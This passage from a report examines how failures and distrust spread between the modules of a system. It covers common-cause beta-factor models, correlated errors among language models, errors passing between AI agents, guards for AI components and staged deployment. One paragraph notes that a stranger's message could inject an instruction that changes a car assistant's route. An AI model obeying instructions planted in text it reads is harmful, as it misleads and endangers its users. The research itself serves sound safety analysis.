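- They make it possible to switch off the cruise control while the lane keeping runs. This works only if the lane keeping can do without the planned speed, so they also have to test it that way.

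Boundary checks catch impossible values more easily than plausible but wrong ones. If the cruise control sends a planned speed of 90 km/h and then accelerates to 110, the check accepts the 90 because it is a normal speed, and the lane keeping enters the bend set for the wrong speed.

Modules can also cause trouble when each works as specified and there is no fault to contain. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while a simpler emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard.

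### Failures with a common cause

The two power supplies may draw on the same battery, and if it dies, both functions stop at once. Engineers often describe such common causes with Fleming's beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) identifies as the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from events that make all the components fail together. If each of two components fails with probability p, then approximately

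chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes. The second is the chance that both components happen to fail for reasons of their own.

Suppose that the cruise control and the lane keeping each fail on 1% of trips, and that a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. Both then fail on

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108, or about 0.11% of trips

If the cruise control and the lane keeping failed independently, both would fail on only 0.01% of trips. The chance that the lane keeping fails on a trip when the cruise control does is 0.108% divided by 1%, or about 11%. The table shows how these figures depend on β.

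| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Trips on which both fail | Chance that lane keeping fails when cruise control does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50% |

With β at 10%, shared causes account for more than nine in ten joint failures. Halving each function's independent failures would lower the joint failure rate only from 0.108% to 0.102%, while halving the shared failures would lower it to 0.058%.

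The 11% is also an average of two very different cases. The lane keeping fails on about 0.9% of trips when the radar broke, and on all of them when the battery died. A driver who knows which happened can therefore judge the lane keeping far better than one who knows only that the cruise control stopped. The 11% also applies only to the same trip. Once a mechanic has replaced a dead battery, it is no reason to doubt the lane keeping, whereas the hidden flaw in the earlier Bayesian example stayed in the car.

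### One language model behind several menus

Now suppose the car has an AI assistant with three menus, for planning routes, summarising messages and answering questions about the car. All three send their requests to one language model, so all three stop working if the connection drops. If an update makes the model worse at reading numbers, the driver may get wrong arrival times, wrong meeting times and wrong tyre pressures.

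But one wrong answer doesn't necessarily predict another. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for questions that a language model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found no detectable pattern when one model's answers were independent draws. A pattern did appear when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a random seed, which fixes the model's random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. The car's menus may therefore be more likely to fail together if they share a prompt as well as a model. But comparing repeated runs would miss a permanent gap in the model's knowledge, which would make the model get the same two questions wrong every time.

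The carmaker could buy each menu's model from a different company, but those models may have learned from much the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

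Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and higher still between accurate models, even from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A carmaker would have gained almost no independence by picking those two models.

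These figures show which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, but to estimate β we need to know how often they fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured this for computer programs by repeating a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents, screened the resulting programs, and ran a million test cases on the 48 that passed. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

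Many of these joint failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous, so giving each program separate memory or processor time would not have prevented them. Even so, when Ron and colleagues grouped the separate programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar partial benefit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs from different models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Using different models therefore works better than using only one, but their failures are still far from independent.

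Comparing models in pairs can understate the risk that many models all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). That was about 2.5 times the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. However, 17 is a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

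Some correlations between models' errors overstate how much the models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two models that always forecast about 50% would both have errors of about −0.5 when the event happened and +0.5 when it didn't. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly even if the models had nothing else in common.

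Except for Ali's, these studies compare models or programs attempting the same task. The assistant's menus handle different tasks, so the carmaker can't get their β from this research. The carmaker would have to count how often, say, route planning and message summaries fail on the same trip.

Even for a single task, β is hard to estimate. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read hazard codes for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical, and combined the answers by majority vote. They applied a version of the beta-factor model but had to assume a range of values for the shared fraction. The two weaker models never failed together, although about three joint failures would be expected if failures were independent. This is weak evidence against shared causes, because one model's failures all came from a single chemical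 and the other's from three others. All the failures occurred among the seven chemicals in the harder group, so the chance that the two models would fail on different chemicals was already 4/7. Because the failures were concentrated in so few chemicals, repeating each one ten times added little information about shared causes.

The voting rule was also a shared part. It corrected 36 of the 37 runs in which one model failed. In the other run, a server error removed one model's answer, so the remaining two had to agree, and a single omission spoiled the result.

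### Errors that pass between modules

A dead battery stops two functions at once, but an error can also start in one module and pass to the next. Suppose the assistant misreads a message, and its summary puts the driver's meeting in Leeds instead of Leicester. The route planner uses the summary and directs her to Leeds. It has worked correctly on what it received, but she has good reason not to follow its route. The beta factor doesn't describe this case well, because the error can pass only from the summary to the route.

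Such errors are hard to stop when modules exchange text. A simple rule can reject a speed of 900 km/h, but it can't tell that "Leeds" is the wrong destination, because Leeds is a valid one. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that current language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read. A stranger's message could therefore contain an instruction that changes the route. Syed and colleagues state that failures in AI agent systems often cross module boundaries, but they don't measure how often.

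*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on 95 failed runs of AI agent systems. The error stayed within one domain of the system in 10 runs, crossed two domains in 42 and crossed three or more in 43. In the most common path, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and someone or something then acted on it. The median distance from the origin of the error to its visible symptom was five recorded steps.

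That distance makes it hard to know which component to distrust. The driver who ends up in Leeds will probably blame the route planner, when she should doubt the summaries. But the study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often a boundary stopped an error and the run succeeded.

A shared model can make the spread of mistakes between agents worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents running on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so an agent that receives another's mistake is less able to correct it.

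### Guard the AI parts or assure them?

Assuring a system means giving good reasons to believe that its dangerous failures are rare enough. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assuring systems that contain AI. One places as little trust as possible in the AI parts and surrounds them with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can assure by conventional means. The other tries to assure the AI parts themselves through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards but treat the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

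A guard works best when it can detect danger without AI. For example, an uncrewed aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can measure the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the edge, whatever the AI does.

Lane keeping is harder to guard independently. Suppose a neural network steers the car, and a guard overrides it whenever the car comes within 20 cm of a lane marking. If the guard locates the marking with the same camera software, it will miss whatever the network misses. A radar that triggers emergency braking is more independent, but it can't detect a car drifting off an empty road, and drivers won't tolerate sudden braking at every false alarm.

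These weaknesses are the best argument for assuring the AI itself, which could detect trouble earlier and respond more smoothly, but it is hard to prove that it does. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a self-driving car may need a rate of fatal failure near one in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years to establish by testing alone. For conventional software, engineers get the remaining confidence from understanding how the program works, but they don't yet understand large neural networks well enough to do this.

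Adding a second, different AI system reduces risk much less if the two systems share some failures. If each system fails once in 10,000 uses and they are independent, both fail once in 100 million. If a tenth of the failures are shared, both fail about once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate independence at the level that a safety claim based on two systems would need. They would still include the second system because it should make the crude emergency guard act less often, but they would base the safety claim on the guard.

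For the car, it seems right to let the AI do most of the steering and to base the strongest safety claims on parts that engineers can analyse. Where no simple guard can detect the danger, the carmaker has to make a weaker claim or restrict the function to easier roads.

### From components to the whole system

Engineers who know how each component behaves may be able to work out how the whole system behaves. Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *Trust by design*, show this for a model of a shop's refund department. The model's six modules receive a claim, choose a staff member to decide it, allow that person to be replaced once, decide the claim, and inform the customer of an approval or a rejection.

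To show that every claim is eventually approved or rejected, Fettke and Reisig state what each module causes. Receiving a claim causes it to join the list of received claims, a received claim and a free member of staff cause an assignment, an assigned claim causes a decision, and so on. They then chain these statements to prove the result for the whole department, without checking every possible order of events.

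Fettke and Reisig prove that claims don't get stuck, not that the decisions are right. The proof also depends on an authorised member of staff being free. If the only person authorised to handle a product claimed a refund on it, nobody could decide the claim, because staff may not decide their own. The case study includes no AI component and no test of what people trust, and they leave the full theory to future work. "Trust" in their title means that a system deserves trust, not that anyone trusts it.

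The method would still be useful for the car. Engineers might show that the lane keeping works if the camera locates the markings to within 10 cm, the steering responds in time and the power stays on. That conclusion still holds after a cruise control failure if the failure can't affect any of these conditions. Engineers can also use the list of conditions to see which failures would put the lane keeping in doubt.

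Engineers can rarely make such firm statements about AI components, but they can combine estimates instead. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes measuring how each agent responds to wrong inputs and combining the results along the connections between agents to predict how far an error will spread. Tunctürk and colleagues tried something similar with their three models. They calculated from each model's separate record that the voting system should fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of uses. Fitting to the actual votes gave a range of 1.2% to 5.0%. The ranges overlap, but both come from the same runs, so the comparison checks whether the estimates are consistent and doesn't show that the method predicted failures successfully.

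### What an assurance case could state

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as consisting of claims about the system, evidence such as tests and inspections, and an argument that connects the two. A large claim rests on smaller ones, each of which needs its own support.

Engineers usually write an assurance case to argue that a system is safe, but they could also use one to state which functions a given failure puts in doubt. For the car, the top claim might be that a radar failure doesn't affect lane keeping. It would rest on smaller claims that lane keeping uses no radar data, that a crash of the cruise control program can't take memory or processor time from lane keeping, and that lane keeping works without the planned speed. Engineers could support these claims by inspecting the interfaces, crashing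 the program on purpose and driving with the radar unplugged.

To find the relevant failures, they could use a method from Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. It lists every point at which people and machines exchange information, asks how each exchange might fail, and traces the failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. The effects include what people do. In their invented air traffic control example, a controller who repeatedly can't understand an AI's recommendations may start to ignore them all. The results for the car might look like this:

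| What has failed | Is the lane keeping in doubt? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | No | Inspection of its inputs, and test drives without the radar |
| Cruise control program | No, if resources are isolated | Tests that crash the program or overload the processor |
| Battery | Yes | Wiring diagram showing the shared supply |
| Cause unknown | Yes, until someone finds the cause | Diagnosis of the failure |

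The last row matters because an assurance case is only as complete as its list of causes. If the cruise control fails in a way nobody predicted, the engineers may also have missed a connection to the lane keeping.

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, argues that different audiences need different arguments. A regulator wants evidence that the system meets a standard, while an operator also needs training, experience and a well-designed interface to rely on it appropriately. Tate warns that giving people data doesn't automatically produce the right trust, and that design and testing alone can't build trust into a system.

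Evidence that persuades people may also have little to do with the machine. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. As Tate notes, this was irrelevant to regulators, though it may well have reassured passengers.

None of this work shows that an assurance case changes operators' trust. Tate offers an argument, and neither Fettke and Reisig nor Larwood and colleagues tested their methods on operators. The closest evidence comes from the earlier studies. In the study of state algorithms, learning about separate contractors made people less wary of a second algorithm. In the study of four drones, accuracy figures didn't stop distrust from spreading between them, but those figures didn't show whether the drones could share a fault.

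Researchers could test whether drivers understand this evidence by giving some of them a short version of the table in a simulator and then making either the radar or the battery fail. Drivers who understood the table should keep using lane keeping after the radar fails, but take the wheel at once after the battery fails. If drivers trusted lane keeping equally in both cases, the table would have reassured them without helping them tell which failures affect it.

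## Can introducing functions in stages limit the loss of trust?

A carmaker also decides when drivers get each function. It could sell the car with only cruise control, then switch on lane keeping through a software update once the cruise control has worked well for a few months. In staged deployment, a maker adds functions, users or settings step by step, and each step depends on how well the previous one worked.

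Introducing functions in stages leaves fewer untested functions for distrust to spread to. If lane keeping is added after cruise control and then fails, drivers can weigh the failure against the good record cruise control already has.

When a carmaker stages a release by user group, it gives lane keeping to a few drivers first, so that fewer people see an early failure. Suppose a flaw makes lane keeping fail on one trip in 1,000, and each driver makes ten trips before engineers fix it. A release to 1,000 drivers would then lead to about ten failures, and a release to 100,000 drivers to about 1,000. But a driver who experiences a failure may distrust the rest of her car as much as she would have if everyone had received lane keeping at once. She may also tell others, and hearing about the failure may be enough to lower their trust, since the people who lowered their opinion of a second state's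 algorithm had only read about the first state's.

A function could also be introduced one setting at a time. Lane keeping, for example, might be allowed on motorways first and in towns later, so that drivers get to know it where it fails least. But its record on motorways is weak evidence of how well it will work in towns, so a driver who trusts it as much in towns as on motorways may trust it too much.

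Companies already combine these methods. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, paying ChatGPT users could send it text, while OpenAI tested image input with a single partner. It announced image input for paying users that September. This example shows that companies use the practice, but it isn't evidence of how the practice affects trust.

### How many failures does a user meet?

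Suppose that a product has five functions, that each fails in 2% of sessions independently of the others, and that a user needs all of them in every session. Her chance of meeting at least one failure in her first 20 sessions is

five functions released together: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87, or 87%

one function released alone: 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33, or 33%

Introducing functions in stages greatly reduces the number of failures a user meets early on, but the later functions still fail once they are added. If the maker adds one function every 20 sessions, the user meets six failures on average in her first 100 sessions instead of ten, but only because she lacks some functions for much of that time. Once she has all five, she meets a failure in about 9.6% of sessions, the same as if she had had them all from the first day. If the functions share most of their causes of failure, staging makes less difference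 even at the start, because several functions then fail in the same session.

Staging does change how long a record the other functions have when one fails. When all five functions are released together, about 40% of users experience a failure in their first five sessions, before any function has much of a record. In the earlier new-car example, one failure raised the expected failure rate of an unused function from 6.8% to 37%, but barely changed the rate for a function that had worked ten times. If drivers reason this way, stages of about ten sessions would protect their trust well.

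Rarer failures would require much longer stages. In the earlier example of very rare failures, canceling one failure took about 2,560 successes, and few makers could wait for that many before releasing the next function.

An update can also make the record from earlier stages less informative. If the software that adds lane keeping changes code that the cruise control uses, the cruise control's past successes are weaker evidence of how well it works now. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, an Institute for Defense Analyses roadmap for testing military AI, that after one decision process changes, testers may have to retest others they have already certified.

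Staging could even backfire. Users of the first release can judge the product only by its one function, and a third of them see that function fail within 20 sessions. Some of those users may distrust the second function before they try it.

### Does a good record protect trust?

The argument for staging by function assumes that people give a good record its due weight. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) compared errors made before a run of successes with errors made after one. They asked 364 people online to imagine they were military operators or social media moderators and to check an image classifier's work.

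Each participant saw 14 images, the classifier's label for each one, and then the correct answer. The classifier made either no errors or a single false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. The false alarm was serious for some participants and minor for others. The table shows participants' average trust at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| When the error came | Serious error | Minor error |
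|---|---|---|
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random point | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |

Minor errors made almost no difference. Trust ended lowest when a serious error came on the last image, even though the classifier had just labelled 13 images correctly. The order of correct and incorrect labels shouldn't matter under Bayes' rule, unless the participant suspects that the classifier is getting worse.

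This result seems to count against staging, but participants rated their trust only once, so the design can't separate any protection from earlier successes from recovery after an error. Those who saw the error first then watched 13 correct labels before rating their trust, while those who saw it last had no time to regain trust. Trust may have fallen just as far in both groups at the moment of the error. Ratings immediately before and after each error would have shown whether it did.

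The 0.26-point gap between early and late serious errors is also uncertain. The paper doesn't list it among the significant comparisons, and if the groups had about 45 people each, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to half a point. The two groups that saw no errors differed by 0.14 points, presumably by chance. Freel and colleagues report an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.04 for both severity and timing, but their analysis table implies about 0.01 for severity and 0.06 for timing.

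Freel and colleagues conclude that late, serious errors damage trust most when the stakes are high, because the comparisons were significant only in the military version. But trust was lower after such errors in both versions, by 0.85 points in the military version and 0.55 in the social media version, and the full analysis found no significant difference between the two settings. Earlier research on timing is also inconclusive. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Luebbers and colleagues in which a robot lost more trust by failing at the end of a task, and one by Rossi and colleagues in which serious errors did more damage at the beginning.

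Thirteen correct labels are weak evidence that a classifier is reliable, because one that is wrong 20% of the time gets 13 in a row right about once in 18 attempts.

### What each success and failure does

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, avoided the problem of the single rating by asking about trust after every trial. Their 75 participants studied pictures and then did 40 trials of a memory test. On each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, read an automated aid's recommendation, and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group.

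A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, so it took about three successes to make up for one failure. At those rates, trust grows only if the aid is right more than about three-quarters of the time. After the last trial, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group.

The stronger reaction to failures isn't necessarily a bias. Someone judging whether an aid is 70% or 90% reliable should give one failure as much weight as about four successes. Yang and colleagues did find signs of bias in another comparison. When participants had first chosen correctly, wrong advice lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points if it led them to a wrong final answer, but by only 3.7 if they ignored it and were right, although the advice was equally bad.

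The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on how far trust moved after each trial. Participants in the 90% group saw nine successes for every failure and those in the 70% group only about two, so the longer runs of success did not noticeably reduce the effect of a failure on trust. With about 25 people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The experiment also had only one aid, so it can't show whether staging protects trust in the functions that didn't fail, as it is meant to.

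A record of faultless operation may protect trust in a system's other functions when one fails. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated plant, according to Yang and colleagues, participants did 60 trials over three days, and the first pump fault came on trial 26. Trust in the pump dropped sharply despite its good record, but trust in the other subsystems held. The smart-home participants also saw 12 faultless trials before the living-room lights began to fail, and they kept their trust in the other rooms. In the gauge experiments, where distrust did spread, the faulty aid made errors throughout. However, these experiments differ in many other ways, and none of them varied the length of the record.

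Yang and colleagues' results also give makers a reason to start with functions and settings where mistakes are unlikely to do harm, since harmless failures reduced trust less. But correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when participants' first choice had been wrong, and by only 1.2 when it had been right. A driver who could easily steer by herself on an empty motorway may gain little trust from watching the lane-keeping system do it. Soh and colleagues' participants, who had seen a robot succeed, also extended their trust less readily to harder tasks than to easier ones. A maker that starts with the safest function may therefore gain little trust that carries over to later functions.

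### What can a maker do after a failure?

If the cruise control fails, the carmaker can withdraw it and leave the lane keeping switched on, provided the lane keeping can run without it. The driver then sees no more cruise control failures and continues to see the lane keeping work. Suppose that contagion has lowered her trust in the lane keeping by ten points, and that each good trip restores 1.5 points, about the average gain in the picture experiment. Her trust would then recover in about seven trips. Withdrawing both functions would stop this recovery.

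The driver's trust in the cruise control is harder to restore because she can't see it work while it is switched off. When the carmaker brings it back, she may still distrust it as much as she did on the day it failed. Bringing it back first on easy roads would let her see it work again at little risk.

Explaining the cause could restore trust in the lane keeping sooner. In the new-car example, suppose the carmaker says that the fault was in a radar that only the first function uses. If the driver fully believes this, the failure is no longer evidence of a shared flaw, and the second function's expected failure rate drops from 37% back to 6.8%. But a company has an interest in blaming a single part. If the driver thinks there is a 30% chance that the company would blame the radar even if a shared flaw had caused the failure, she should still expect the second function to fail about 25% of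 the time. Any further drop would have to come from her own experience with the function.

Explanations may also work less well after serious failures. Freel and colleagues cite research by Correia and colleagues in which a robot's explanations did little to repair trust when its fault had serious consequences. In Freel and colleagues' own study, participants judged the same recovery differently. After the classifier got the first image wrong and the others right, one moderator called it a "surprisingly really good AI tool", while another participant wrote that the same record "doesn't mean anything".

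It is still unclear whether repairing trust in one function also repairs trust in the others. Atchley's thesis was meant to test this but couldn't, because distrust had not spread to the other tasks.

### Where does the proposal come from?

Porter and colleagues recommend both staged deployment and modular design for military systems, but their aim is to make the systems testable. Some systems are too dangerous to test fully in real conditions and too complicated to simulate convincingly. For these, Porter and colleagues suggest "Graded Autonomy with Limited Capability Fielding", a method that copies the way hospitals train junior doctors, who start with low-risk tasks under supervision and take on riskier ones as they prove themselves.

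Their example is an autonomous fighter aircraft that already has all its capabilities. Testers first certify it for reconnaissance alone. While it flies those missions, it records what it would have done with the capabilities it isn't yet allowed to use, such as jamming an enemy's electronics. If evaluators judge those decisions good enough, they approve electronic attack as well, at first with a person authorising each use. They then repeat the process with riskier tasks and less supervision.

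Modular design supports this method because testers can record the output of each module. If the aircraft misidentifies a target, they can check these records to find where the error began.

The recorded decisions might also limit contagion, since they give a capability a track record before anyone has to depend on it. Operators who could see them would also see the mistakes, but harmless mistakes seem to reduce trust less. However, the record can only show what the aircraft would have decided, not whether the decision would have worked.

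Porter and colleagues advise testers to measure trust separately for each task and set of conditions, because a single rating for the whole system hides the differences. They also want some tests in which operators are free not to use the system, since troops leave behind or switch off a good deal of equipment they are supposed to use. In discussing trust, they don't consider whether a failure in one task could lower trust in another.

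Other writers on military AI do not propose staging as a cure for contagion either. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) report in *Trusted Partners* that few US military research programmes on AI and autonomy directly study trust in human-machine teams. More of the effort goes into features such as transparency and reliability, to try to build trust into the system, an approach Tate rejects. The fighter-pilot researchers come closest to addressing modularity. Dolan reports in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* that they want future studies to examine whether more varied systems and operator training reduce the pull-down effect.

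None of the experiments described so far compares people who receive several functions at once with people who receive them in stages, so the idea that staging limits contagion is plausible but untested. A military programme that followed Porter and colleagues' advice could begin to test it, because it would have trust ratings for each task from before and after each new capability was added.
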